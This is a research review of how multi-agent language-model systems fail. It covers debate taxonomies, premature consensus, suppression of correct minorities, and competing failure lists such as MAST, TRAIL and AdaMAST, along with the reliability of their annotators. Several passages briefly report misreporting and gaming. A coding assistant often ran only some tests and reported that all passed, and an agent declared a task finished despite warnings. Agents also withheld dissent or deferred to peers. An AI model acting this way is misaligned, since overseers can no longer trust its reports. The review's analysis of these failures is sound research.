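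Some of the low counts depend on how the list divides similar behaviour. Sycophancy, which includes deferring to the majority, appears in only one debate. But in 1,053 debates agents agreed because others did, which counts as a subtype of premature consensus.

Three people then annotated each of 200 randomly chosen failed debates. They first described the problems in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy, and 93% of the problems they named fitted one of its failure modes. They then applied the taxonomy themselves. Their agreement on failure modes was 0.73, the number of labels they shared divided by the number they used in total. Compared with the final human labels, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84, which penalises both missed and superfluous labels. Neither measure subtracts chance agreement as kappa does, and agreement is easier to reach when two categories apply to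 most of the debates. The check also covered only failed debates, so it doesn't show how well the labels work on debates that succeed.

### Errors in successful debates

The 94.9% figure for recovery failures is less informative than it seems, because the category covers any error the group did not repair, and a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost always left something unrepaired. To find out which errors matter, Pitre and colleagues needed successful debates for comparison.

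The researchers sampled 500 successful debates, all with more than one round and none about coding. GPT-5.4-nano listed every error that it could support with a quotation, without knowing whether the final answer was right. It found at least one error in 91.2% of these debates, and an average of 2.4 errors per debate. The researchers compared these debates with the 2,277 failed debates from the same datasets, weighted to the same mix of subjects. The failure rates in this table therefore differ from those for the whole collection.

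| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Any recovery failure | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Any consensus failure | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Any coordination failure | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Any reasoning failure | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Any tool or evidence failure | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Premature consensus | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The main finding of Pitre and colleagues is that successful groups also make mistakes but, unlike failed groups, recover from them. If this is right, it implies that developers should work on how groups handle disagreement before they try to prevent individual mistakes.

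However, the labelling was blind to the outcome only for the successful debates. The labels for the failed debates come from the original evidence cards, for which the model was told to explain why the debate had failed. A model told that the answer is wrong will probably label more agreements premature. The instructions clearly made some difference, because communication errors were more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%). The researchers attribute this to minor problems that the model reported only under the blind instructions. The same difference in instructions could partly explain why the rates of reasoning errors were equal.

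A smaller dataset in the same study avoids this problem. It contains 152 pairs of debates, where both debates in a pair address the same question but only one reaches the right answer. A model labelled all 304 debates without being shown the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 debates and failed recovery after disagreement in 136. Both were about as common in debates that ended with the right answer as in those that ended with a wrong one.

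This seriously weakens the main finding, at least for those two failure modes. In the larger comparison, the failed debates may have had harder questions as well as less neutral labels, and either could have produced the gap. The definitions also differed somewhat, because the researchers had to remove any mention of the correct answer from the definition of failed recovery. They did not repeat the test for persistent wrong framing, which shows the largest gap. The evidence still supports the finding that errors are common in successful debates.

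### How a debate develops round by round

In the failed debates, the first round had the most individual mistakes, such as misreading the question or making a bad inference. The total number of errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Reasoning errors became less common and consensus errors more common. Later rounds had fewer new errors, and a larger share of them were failures to correct old ones. Part of this order follows from the definitions, because agents can't follow a majority before they have seen one, or fail to correct a mistake nobody has made.

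In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different providers judge whether programs were correct, first independently and then after seeing each other's verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. On 291 programs, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the exchange, disagreement among the models flagged about two thirds of the panel's errors. After two more rounds it flagged none, because every wrong verdict was unanimous.

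As in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, much of this would have happened without peers. When Shu asked the models only to look again, unanimity rose about 80% as much. The 291 programs were also easier than average, because Shu had to drop every program on which a model gave an unreadable verdict, and this happened more often on contested programs. Whether agents conform to their peers or converge just from taking a second look, a developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning sign has to record it before the second round.

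Once a group has agreed on a wrong answer, further discussion rarely helps. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents often corrected a misread question later, but wrong framings and premature agreements tended to last until the end. After a premature agreement, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as in comparable debates. This is a correlation, and premature agreement also followed ignored results. Agents' stated confidence rose by about 10 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 6 in those that ended with a right one. Even in the debates that ended wrong, final confidence averaged 89 out of 100.

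Two other studies examined failed debates by hand. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) assigned one main cause to each of 100 failures. In 65, agents reinforced each other's wrong assumptions, and in another 17 the right answer came up but was not selected as the final answer. For *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), eight experts examined 170 debates in which the answer got worse over seven turns. The most common problem was lack of progress (35%), followed by poor feedback (26%) and lack of clarity (25%). In that study, agents nearly always first agreed within two turns, so the remaining turns mostly gave them a chance to change an answer they already agreed on.

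Longer debates are also less accurate. In the runs by Pitre and colleagues, 82% of the debates that ended after one round reached the right answer, compared with 46% of the longer ones. This doesn't show that the extra rounds lowered accuracy, because agents take longer to agree on harder questions.

### When the first majority is wrong

A better way to judge a debate is to compare its final answer with the majority's first answer. Pitre and colleagues did this for all the debates outside coding, including the successful ones:

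- In 40.6%, the first majority was wrong and the final answer was also wrong.
- In 35.0%, the majority was right and the group kept its answer.
- In 20.7%, the majority was wrong and the group ended with the right answer.
- In 3.6%, the majority was right and the group ended with a wrong answer.

The researchers emphasise that wrong majorities were about twice as likely to stay wrong as to recover. But far more groups improved than got worse. The first majority was right in 39% of debates, and the final answer was right in 56%. This result is more favourable than that of Wynn and colleagues, although these debates had no control group of agents that reconsidered alone. A large part of the gain also comes from the medical questions, where the first majority was right in only 7% of debates. About half of the medical debates included an agent that gave no answer at some point, so some of those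 "wrong" majorities may have been agents that had not yet chosen an answer. Debate made answers to ethical questions worse, with 12% of groups abandoning a right majority and 3% recovering from a wrong one.

Correct minorities did badly, especially in large groups:

| Agents in the group | Correct minority, right final answer | Correct minority, wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% |
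| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% |

The two columns together show that the minority's answer won in 41% of these cases with three agents but in only 12% with seven. A single dissenter in a group of seven faces six opponents instead of two. The right-hand column alone could mislead, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one agent that is right.

Minority suppression also occurs with newer models. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined panels of medical agents that ran on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. In one case, a minority correctly identified enlarged ventricles on a brain scan, but the agent that combined the opinions adopted the view of the two agents that thought the ventricles were normal. This kind of failure occurred in 5% of all cases. The rate was under 4% when the panel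 first combined its opinions and 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Some of that increase is probably due to selection, because several of these systems stop once the agents agree, so only disputed cases reach the later rounds.

Agents may also withhold dissent, as Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in tests where each agent had different clues (*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*).

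### Which changes to the design helped

To test the design of the debates, Pitre and colleagues compared groups of agents that answered the same questions but differed in one respect. Of the differences tested, only access to evidence had a large effect. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several texts, retrieving relevant passages cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Premature consensus and wrong framing also became less common. The improvement is not surprising, because agents without the passages had to answer from memory. The result suggests that some failures that look like problems with the discussion start with missing facts.

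Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often failed to recover after an agent gave no answer, and more often suppressed a correct minority. The added agents ran on different models, some of them larger, so group size was not the only thing that changed. Having a supervisor question the agents and make the final decision reduced switching back and forth between answers, but not the overall failure rate. Assigning roles such as sceptic or verifier had no detectable effect.

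The raw accuracy figures seem to contradict the result on roles because one role, the evidence reader, had access to the supporting text. On one of the two sets of fact-combining questions, three agents with roles were right 71% of the time, compared with 39% for three agents that saw only the question. Agents that all had access to the evidence and no special roles did about as well, at 74%.

These null results do not rule out small benefits. Most configurations answered only 100 questions, so the comparisons could easily miss an improvement of a few points. When Li and colleagues increased groups from two agents to six, accuracy rose by about that much, from 53.4% to 56.6% on mathematics problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on problems with images. Extra rounds of debate added little or nothing.

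Pitre and colleagues also built an early-warning model that predicts whether an error will begin in the next round. Its inputs come only from the agents' answers and stated confidence, and include how evenly the group is split and how many agents have just changed their answers. They trained and tested it on the 304 paired debates. It caught 69% of cases of premature consensus, and 60% of its warnings for this error were correct. A rule that warns whenever agents disagree caught 97%, but only 45% of its warnings were correct.

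Even a correct warning of premature consensus does little to predict whether the final answer will be wrong, because premature consensus was about as common in debates that reached the right answer as in those that reached a wrong one. The researchers suggest responding to a warning by checking the evidence or asking the agents again, but they have not tested whether this improves the answers.

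## Do studies of other systems find the same failures?

Researchers who annotated other systems found some of the same failures, with agents that broke instructions, repeated failed steps and lost earlier information. But most of their lists have no category for a missing or faulty check, which accounts for almost a quarter of the MAST labels. They also include failures that MAST has no category for, such as misreading what a tool returns. The studies differed both in the systems they covered and in what the researchers decided to label.

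### Every error or only the decisive one

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labelled every error they could find in 148 traces from two systems. The first system has a manager agent that directs a search agent on GAIA questions, and the second is a single agent that repairs code for SWE-bench Lite. Four annotators with debugging experience found 841 errors, nearly six per trace, and rated the impact of each. They used about twenty categories in three groups: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total.

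That share is a poor guide to what makes runs fail. Annotators rated about 44% of the errors in this group as low impact. Deshpande and colleagues also deliberately provoked some errors in the coding agent by adding rules, such as a limit on output length. In one trace, the agent printed a tool's entire output although its instructions allowed only 500 characters. This counts as an error whether or not it affected the repair.

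Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, looked for the point of no return instead. Three annotators marked every failure in a trace and then picked out the critical one, the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. They gave it exactly one of nine categories. Their 170 failed runs come from four sources:

- 39 runs of a single agent that serves simulated customers of an online shop
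- 42 runs of Flash, a system of several agents that diagnoses faults in cloud services
- 44 runs of Magentic-One
- 45 runs from earlier collections, including MAST's

The annotators developed the categories on the first three sources and then froze them, so the last source was a test of whether the categories transfer. The average kappa was 0.89 on 30 traces that all three annotators labelled independently.

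Counting all errors gives very different totals from counting only critical ones. In the 44 Magentic-One runs, the annotators marked 295 failures, of which only 44 could be critical, one per run. If an agent misreads a web page and then repeats the same useless search ten times, a list of every error would contain mostly repetition, but only the misreading would be labeled critical. This may be why step repetition, the most common label in MAST, isn't among the nine categories.

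Across the four sources combined, misreading a tool's output was the critical failure in about 31% of runs, and departing from an instruction or an agreed plan was the critical failure in 24%. The sources differed, though. The shop agent most often failed because it lacked information about what the customer wanted (33%). In a fifth of the Magentic-One runs, a safety rule or an access restriction stopped the agents.

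*Aegis* (2025) also finds that agents misuse correct information they already have. With GPT-4.1, it attributes 75% of failures on airline tasks, 88% on retail tasks and 60% on file tasks to this problem, but only 33% on tasks with customer records. This category is broader than misreading because it includes agents that broke a rule they had been given.

Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, sorted failures by the phase of work in which they arose. They gave 34 small programming tasks to TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen, each with two base models, and 104 of the 204 runs failed. Three of the researchers read the logs and settled on 19 causes under planning, execution and the final response. They illustrate the most common failure in each phase with a case:

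- In planning, an agent asked the user to confirm a method that the request already specified, and the run stopped there.
- In execution, an agent had to count the functions listed on a web page. Its code assumed that every tag of a certain type marked a function, but pages also use that tag for other things.
- In the response phase, an extra space in a column name caused an error. The agent tried another approach, which also failed, and went on until it had used up its permitted rounds.

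The planning case is the reverse of the failure to ask for clarification listed in MAST. Instructing agents to ask more questions could fix the MAST failure but make the planning failure worse.

### Which categories correspond

In this table, a dash means that a list has no separate category for the failure. The matches are approximate because they are based on the wording of the definitions.

| Failure | MAST | Deshpande and colleagues | Barke and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
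|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an instruction | Disobeyed task specification | Instruction non-compliance | Instruction or plan adherence failure | Formatting issue, in part |
| Misunderstands the goal or plans badly | Disobeyed task specification, in part | Incorrect problem identification | Intent–plan misalignment | Improper task decomposition |
| Repeats steps without progress | Step repetition | Resource abuse | – | Failed self-refinement |
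| Loses earlier information | Loss of conversation history | Context handling failure | – | Context window limit |
| Lacks information from the user | Failure to ask for clarification | – | Under-specified user intent | – |
| Keeps back or ignores information another agent needs or sent | Information withholding, ignored input | Task orchestration error, in part | Invention of information, in part | – |
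| Checks the result badly or not at all | No, incomplete or incorrect verification | – | – | – |
| Misreads a tool's output | – | Tool output misinterpretation | Misinterpretation of tool output | – |
| Makes up facts | – | Hallucination | Invention of information | – |
| Calls a tool incorrectly | – | Formatting error, in part | Invalid invocation | Incorrect API usage |
| Receives a request that no tool can fulfil | – | – | Intent not supported | Unrealistic planning, in part |
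| Meets a safety rule or access restriction | – | Authentication error, in part | Guardrails triggered | – |
| Suffers a platform or setup fault | – | Service, timeout and setup errors | System failure | Improper environment setup |

Even when two lists describe the same behaviour, their labels can make it hard to recognise. In one trace that Deshpande and colleagues labelled, the manager wrote that it would now call the search agent, but its code only printed the request on the screen. They call this a tool selection error. An annotator using MAST would probably mark it as a reasoning-action mismatch, and might not notice from either label that the handoff never took place.

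The verification row is the most surprising. Barke and colleagues could rarely choose a bad check as the critical failure, because the mistake the check should have caught came earlier and the agent never recovered from it. Their list therefore doesn't show how many of these runs a better verifier could have saved.

Problems between agents are also rare outside MAST, partly because the shop agent and the coding agent work alone and can't withhold information from another agent. Similarly, the taxonomy of failed debates has a category for suppressed minorities, which would make little sense for agents arranged as an assembly line.

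Failures that MAST has no category for are much more common in some systems than in others. Four of Barke and colleagues' categories have no MAST counterpart: invalid tool calls, unsupported requests, safety or access blocks, and system faults. When they had a language model apply their categories to 1,022 MAST traces, it assigned one of these four to 7.6% of the traces. In their own hand-labelled runs, the four account for about 15% of critical failures overall and 13 of the 44 in Magentic-One, whose traces were not used in developing MAST's definitions.

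Studies of benchmark runs may also record fewer platform faults than developers encounter. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) combines failures described in research papers with records from GitHub, where developers share code and report problems. Failures of external tools or services account for 11 of the 397 records from the literature and 315 of the 1,196 from GitHub. These are shares of recorded failures, not failure rates, and people are probably more likely to report a broken service than a weak argument in an agent's answer. Still, a gap this large suggests that a list built only from benchmark traces will miss some of the failures that occur in ordinary use.

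### Symptoms and causes

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to MAST in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*. They argue that it names symptoms, so a developer who learns that an agent repeats steps still doesn't know what to repair. They make the same criticism of the list by Lu and colleagues, which includes an entry for an infinite loop with the same response.

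Ma and colleagues collected 307 failures from ten systems on Dify and Coze, two platforms on which users assemble agents from ready-made blocks with little programming. All but 14 came from their own tests. Three annotators looked for the earliest block whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and then assigned a cause at one of three levels:

- **Agent:** the most common level, mainly because of limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning and poorly written prompts.
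- **Structure:** less common, with missing checks on input and badly arranged dependencies between blocks as the main causes.
- **Platform:** the least common, including network trouble and unavailable services.

In 32% of the failures, the problem became visible in a different block from the one that caused it. For example, a travel assistant produced a plan that didn't fit the user's time limit because, seven blocks earlier, a planning agent had divided up the task without allowing for travel time. The planning agent made this mistake because its prompt didn't tell it what to consider. The same cause can produce failures in different rows of the table, since one bad prompt can lead to a broken instruction, a poor plan or a loop.

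The annotators identified these causes by reading the traces, so the labels are informed guesses about how a corrected run would have ended.

The level assigned to a failure also depends on convention. Ma and colleagues put a poorly written prompt at the agent level, while MAST treats the instructions given to agents as part of the system's design. Their finding that agent-level failures dominate and MAST's finding that system design is the largest category could therefore both be true of the same runs.

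*AgentDebug* sorts failures by where in the agent they start: memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level operations. A forgotten fact would belong to memory, and a failure to notice a lack of progress would belong to reflection. This sorting helps a developer decide which component to examine, and it suits analysing how an early error spreads through later decisions. But none of the five categories is specific to communication between agents, so a fact that one agent withholds from another has no obvious place.

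### Lists written from a system's own traces

Some of the Berkeley researchers who made MAST now argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) that no list of failures written in advance can be complete. They reason that a role's failures can't be known until someone has created the role, and that identifying a domain's failures requires knowledge of the task. One of their examples is a programming agent that takes the best-looking option at each step when the problem requires comparing whole sequences of choices. Another is an agent that produces a calculation that is numerically consistent but breaks a law of physics. Both could fit under a broad heading in MAST, but a developer couldn't learn from the heading what knowledge was missing.

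Their alternative, AdaMAST, uses language models to write a new list for each system. It sorts failure modes, which it calls codes, along three axes according to where a developer would intervene. System-level codes call for a repair to the software around the agents, role-specific codes for a change to one agent's job, and domain-specific codes for more knowledge about the task. The axes are the same for every system, while the codes come from its traces:

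1. A model reads a sample of traces, describes the domain and works out what role each agent plays. A simple program flags patterns such as loops and cut-off output.
2. The model proposes codes for each axis. For the system and domain axes it may start from general expectations, but it keeps a code only if the traces contain evidence for it. Role-specific codes come entirely from the traces.
3. The model merges duplicates, corrects misplaced codes and looks for gaps.
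4. Four language models use the draft to label five traces that played no part in writing it. AdaMAST accepts the list if their average kappa reaches 0.75 for broad areas of failure and coverage reaches 0.70. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

No human writes a code or labels a trace. The agreement test resembles the rounds in which the MAST annotators refined their definitions, but it is easier to pass than a test in which annotators work alone, because the four models reconcile the errors they found, discuss their codes and share a growing set of rules and examples. Cemri and colleagues also acknowledge that the test measures whether models apply the codes consistently, not whether the codes are correct.

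### How much the induced lists differ

For six domains, including competitive programming, university-level mathematics and a simulated marketplace, AdaMAST produced lists of 13 to 44 codes. Cemri and colleagues compared each pair of lists using the Jaccard index:

overlap = codes in both lists / codes in at least one list

Cemri and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.14 between lists of codes. Two lists of 20 codes would have this overlap if they shared five, since five of their 35 different codes would appear in both. They take this as evidence that a fixed checklist is not enough, because if it were, AdaMAST would keep rediscovering the same codes.

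The low figure is partly due to the method. Two of the three axes are for codes specific to a role or a domain, and system-level codes make up only about 28% of the six lists. For example, the lists for the marketplace and for a set of science questions have the same six system-level codes, but the marketplace list has eight other codes and the science list has ten. If none of those match, the overlap is 6/24, or 0.25, even though the two systems share every system-level failure. Among system-level codes alone, the average overlap across the six domains is 0.47.

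The comparison with human labels is better evidence. Cemri and colleagues had four language models label 117 of the GAIA traces from TRAIL, once with the hand-made list and once with 29 codes that AdaMAST had induced from the traces without seeing the experts' labels. For broad areas of failure (reasoning, planning and system), agreement with the human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with the hand-made list and 0.682 with the induced one. The induced list scored higher even though the experts had used the hand-made list, which should have given the hand-made list an advantage.

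This result covers only three broad areas. On TRAIL's twenty individual categories, agreement with the experts was only about 0.34. The 0.682 figure also comes from a lenient rule that counts an area if any one of the four models marks it. When two models had to mark it, kappa for the induced codes fell to 0.50, and it rose to 0.725 only after the models had to cite evidence and discuss their labels. The advantage may therefore depend on the labelling procedure as well as the codes.

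Cemri and colleagues also found that 28 of the 29 induced codes fit into one of TRAIL's categories. Mixing up two people or two dates, for instance, falls under incorrect problem identification. So TRAIL's hand-made list already covered almost all of these failures, but only in general terms. One induced code describes an orchestrator that doesn't check its own work enough. The researchers matched it to TRAIL's category for task orchestration errors, so poor verification was apparently present in those traces but classified under another name.

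### Fixed lists and recurring failures

A list for one system is most useful if that system keeps failing in the same ways. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, examined failed runs of three systems by hand and needed only three failure types for each:

| System | Most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen-Code, which writes programs | Incorrect code (48%) | Bad division of the task (34%) | Round limit reached (17%) |
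| RCLAgent, which looks for the causes of faults in software systems | Missed a critical trace (53%) | Wrong query for measurements (42%) | Round limit reached (5%) |
| SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs code | Incorrect code (46%) | Looked in the wrong place (28%) | Editing error (26%) |

The percentages are consistent with as few as 29, 19 and 39 failed runs, so rarer failures could easily be missing. The category "incorrect code" is also so broad that it could cover dozens of different mistakes. But the differences between the systems are clear, and a developer of RCLAgent would get little help from a category for bad code.

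*DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a similar pattern over time. An agent worked through 500 tasks, adding lessons as it went, and 115 of its 142 failures resembled at least one later failure. About half resembled five or more. The researchers measured resemblance by using a language model to turn each error description and diagnosis into numbers, which they then compared. Since the tasks came from a single collection, some descriptions would probably look alike even if the underlying mistakes differed. Zhang and colleagues found that the same model was poor at recognising similar traces, although short descriptions may be easier to compare than whole traces.

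AdaMAST's own lists are also dominated by a few codes. In the runs that Cemri and colleagues checked, about a fifth of the codes accounted for 60% to 80% of all labels. The common codes can be specific versions of familiar failures. In a study of Claude Code, a coding assistant, the most common code, found in 41% of sessions, was running only some of the tests and reporting that everything had passed. In MAST, this would count as incomplete verification, but a developer can also see from the longer name which step to change.

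Comparing failure counts requires a fixed list of codes. If one system's list has a code for unfinished derivations and another's has a code for weak negotiation, the two counts can't show which system fails more often. Comparing versions of a single system is just as hard if its list changes. While Cemri and colleagues were improving a system for competition mathematics, its list shrank from 36 codes to 16, so a fall in the number of labels could have come from the new list rather than fewer failures. To compare four versions of that system, they froze one list and applied it to all of them.

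Researchers also continue to write fixed lists. *Diagnosing with Insights* (September 2026) lists ten failure modes for agents in general, grouped under reasoning, control flow and action. Despite the argument against it, MAST did nearly as well as the induced lists in some tests of whether feedback based on such lists helps agents complete their tasks.

The two kinds of list can be used together if each specific code is also assigned to a broad, fixed category. Of the 29 codes induced from TRAIL, 28 could be assigned to one. With both lists, a developer could use the codes to decide what to repair and the categories to compare systems or versions, provided the rule for assigning codes to categories is stable.

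## How far can the labels be trusted?

When MAST's language-model annotator marks a failure mode, human experts agree with it about five times in six. That is accurate enough to show that agents often repeat steps, but it may not be enough to show how often they withhold information. Withholding information is one of the rarest failure modes, and mistakes could account for most of the labels for those. People who applied similar categories to newer runs also agreed with each other less often than MAST's developers did.

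### What the agreement figures rest on

Cemri and colleagues report five kappa values:

| Who labelled | What they labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts with the first definitions | 5 traces | 0.24 |
| The same experts with revised definitions | 10 traces, in two rounds | 0.88 |
| Annotators with the finished definitions | Traces from two unseen systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus | 0.79 |
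| o1 against experts, with definitions only | Human-labelled traces | 0.58 |
| o1 against experts, with definitions and examples | Human-labelled traces | 0.77 |

In their summary, the researchers report the 0.88 as agreement on 15 traces, but five of those are from the first round. On the other ten, each expert made 140 decisions about whether a failure mode was present. If about 16% of those decisions were positive, as in the test of o1 described below, each expert marked around 22 occurrences. That is fewer than two per failure mode on average, and some of the rare ones may never have appeared.

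The 0.88 shows that people who revised the definitions together can apply them consistently, but a newcomer with only the written text might do much worse. The 0.79 on unseen systems is more encouraging. The drop to 0.58 when o1 had no examples suggests that the definitions leave a lot to interpretation, at least for a language model.

### How often the annotator is wrong

The o1 annotator matters most, because it assigned nearly all the published labels. Cemri and colleagues compared its decisions with the experts' for each pair of a trace and a failure mode, and report three figures besides kappa:

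- Accuracy was 0.94: o1 and the experts made the same decision on 94% of pairs.
- Precision was 0.833: when o1 marked a failure mode, the experts had marked it too in 83.3% of cases.
- Recall was 0.77: o1 found 77% of the failure modes that the experts had marked.

Together these figures determine how common failure modes were in the test. Let p be the share of pairs that the experts marked. o1 missed 0.23p and correctly marked 0.77p. Since the correct ones were 83.3% of its labels, it must have wrongly marked another 0.154p. All its mistakes add up to 6% of pairs, so:

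0.23p + 0.154p = 0.06, and p = 0.156

For every 1,000 pairs, the results were therefore roughly these:

| | Experts marked it | Experts did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 marked it | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| o1 did not | 36 | 820 | 856 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

Kappa follows from the totals:

chance agreement = 0.156 × 0.144 + 0.844 × 0.856 = 0.745

kappa = (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.76

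This matches the reported 0.77 apart from rounding, so the published figures are consistent. An annotator that never marked a failure would reach 84% accuracy, which makes o1's 94% less impressive. If the experts were right, one in six of the failures o1 marked was not real (24 of 144), and o1 missed nearly one in four of the real ones (36 of 156).

The test also seems to have been small. The collection contains human labels for only 21 traces, which makes 294 pairs of a trace and a failure mode. If Cemri and colleagues tested o1 on these, the experts had marked about 46 failures and o1 found about 35 of them. With so few cases, its true recall could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%. Each failure mode would have had about three examples on average, and the withheld information mode might have had none, so the test can't show which modes o1 labels well.

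### What the headline shares average over

The 1,642 traces are an uneven mixture:

| System | Traces | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev and MetaGPT | 760 | 46% |
| AG2 | 597 | 36% |
| Magentic-One | 195 | 12% |
| HyperAgent, the AppWorld system and OpenManus | 30 each | 5% |

The two simulated software companies and AG2 supply more than four fifths of the traces. The 597 AG2 traces that *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) reused from the collection are all attempts at mathematics problems or general exam questions. HyperAgent, which repairs existing software and so resembles the coding tools that organisations now use, supplies under 2%. A collection with more repair work and fewer exam questions would have given different shares for each type of failure, and Cemri and colleagues found that the mix of failures changes with the benchmark.

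The number of labels per run also varies with the base model. Two hundred runs used CodeLlama, a coding model from 2023, and received 1,381 labels, or 6.9 per run. Another 200 used a Qwen model and received 506, or 2.5 per run.

The CodeLlama runs' share of all the labels can be estimated from Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a public listing of the data. It has 1,242 traces, exactly 400 fewer than the full collection, and no entries for CodeLlama or Qwen. For each remaining pair of system and model, it gives the share of decisions in which o1 marked a failure mode, from 8.8% to 20.6%. Weighted by the number of traces, these shares come to about 3,100 labels. On this estimate, the CodeLlama runs supply over a quarter of all the labels in the collection, although they are only an eighth of the runs.

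This affects some conclusions more than others. Without the CodeLlama and Qwen runs, step repetition would make up about 15% of the labels, close to the 15.7% with them. But the whole collection now averages about three labels per run, compared with 4.7 in those 400 runs, so the rare failure modes are even rarer across the collection. Withheld information, for example, would occur in under 3% of runs instead of 4%.

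The 0.85% share for withheld information is so low that o1's mistakes become a serious problem. In the test, o1 wrongly marked 24 of the 844 pairs (2.8%) in which the experts found no failure. If it does this equally often for every failure mode, false alarms alone could produce every label for withheld information in the collection. The real rate surely differs between modes, and o1 may tend to miss withholding. Either way, the share is too small to support a claim about how often agents withhold information.

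In the Stanford listing, o1 marked about 18% of its decisions positive on average, close to the 14% in the test against experts, so it doesn't seem to behave very differently on traces that no human checked. However, HyperAgent, the AppWorld system and OpenManus all have the same share, 8.81%, or exactly 37 positive labels in 30 traces for each system. This could be a coincidence or an error in the data.

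### Human annotators on newer runs

For *SymFail*, a dataset published in August 2026, human annotators read every run. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed attempts at web tasks to replay them with changes. The runs come from AG2, Magentic-One and CrewAI, a framework for agents with assigned roles. Three annotators practised on reference examples and then labelled every run independently. They used four categories that Luan and colleagues derived from the most common MAST modes. Agreement is given as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators:

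| Category | Corresponding MAST modes | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a constraint of the task | Disobeyed task specification | 0.70 |
| Repeats itself or stalls | Step repetition, unaware of termination conditions | 0.37 |
| Leaves a problem during the run unresolved | Failure to ask for clarification, task derailment, and execution faults outside MAST | 0.72 |
| Plan, action and outcome do not fit together | Reasoning-action mismatch | 0.69 |

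All three annotators chose exactly the same set of categories in only 52% of runs (kappa 0.57), even though four categories should be easier to apply than fourteen. The lowest figure is the most troubling for MAST, because step repetition and not recognising when to stop together make up 28% of its labels. Annotators can easily see that an agent repeated a step, but they have to judge whether repeating it was a mistake. Luan and colleagues adopted a rule that one justified retry, or a retry with new information, doesn't count.

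A fourth annotator then reviewed each run and set the final labels. In 113 runs (21%), the final set of categories differed from the union of the sets that the first three had proposed. The fourth annotator marked repetition or stalling in 86 runs where none of the first three had, 30% of the runs that ended up with that label. In 16 runs, the fourth annotator removed a broken-constraint label that all three had applied. The final labels depend on one person's judgement, so it's hard to say whether they are better, but the changes show that another review can alter even unanimous labels.

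Annotators also picked one primary category per run, with a kappa of 0.62. Any two annotators made the same choice 90% of the time, which fits that kappa only if one category took about 84% of their choices. In the final labels, no category is primary in more than 38% of runs, so the fourth reader would have had to overrule the average annotator's choice in at least 46% of runs. But by Luan and colleagues' counts, the average annotator's complete answer matched the final one in 58% of runs, which leaves at most 42% in which the choice could have been overruled. These figures can't all be right, so the separate figures for the four categories are safer to use.

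Other researchers have also found some categories hard to apply. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) sorts agent failures into 18 categories but omits six from its main results because two annotators used them too inconsistently. One annotator never used three of those six, including premature termination, which is also a MAST mode.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled runs of multi-agent systems at four stages of failure. They agreed least about made-up values in long chains of deduction (kappa 0.40), because each had a different threshold for what counted. An automated judge agreed much better with the experts' majority vote (0.71) than the experts did with each other. A majority vote evens out differences in strictness, so a judge can score well against it even when the experts apply the category differently.

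### Do newer language models label more reliably?

No published study appears to have tested MAST's o1 annotator against a fresh set of human labels. The closest is *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), an experiment in which a cheap model does the work and can consult a stronger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one primary failure mode from MAST's fourteen for each of over 1,600 failed runs. Human annotation matched its choice in 35 of the 40 runs checked.

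Gemini's agreement of 87.5% is lower than o1's accuracy of 94%, but the two can't be compared directly because most of o1's correct decisions were about failure modes that were absent, while Gemini had to pick the right one out of fourteen. But Gemini's figure comes from only 40 runs, and two failure modes dominated, which made agreement by chance more likely.

The two were incorrect verification and ignored input. Ignored input makes up only 1.9% of the labels in MAST's own collection, but a system built around advice gives an agent more advice to ignore, which would explain the difference. The human check also ruled out the possibility that the advice had got lost. Whenever the stronger model's last message warned that the work was off track, the cheaper model had received the warning and declared the task finished without correcting anything.

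Agreement between two language models varies widely. In *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), two models labelled the same question-answering traces and agreed on 91% of decisions (kappa 0.82). But *BenchTrace* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.23 to 0.64 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash across six kinds of task. That comparison covers only failures that both models had found in roughly the same place, so they had already agreed on what to label. *BenchTrace* attributes some of the lowest values to the more complex lists of failure modes. Human experts settled the disagreements.

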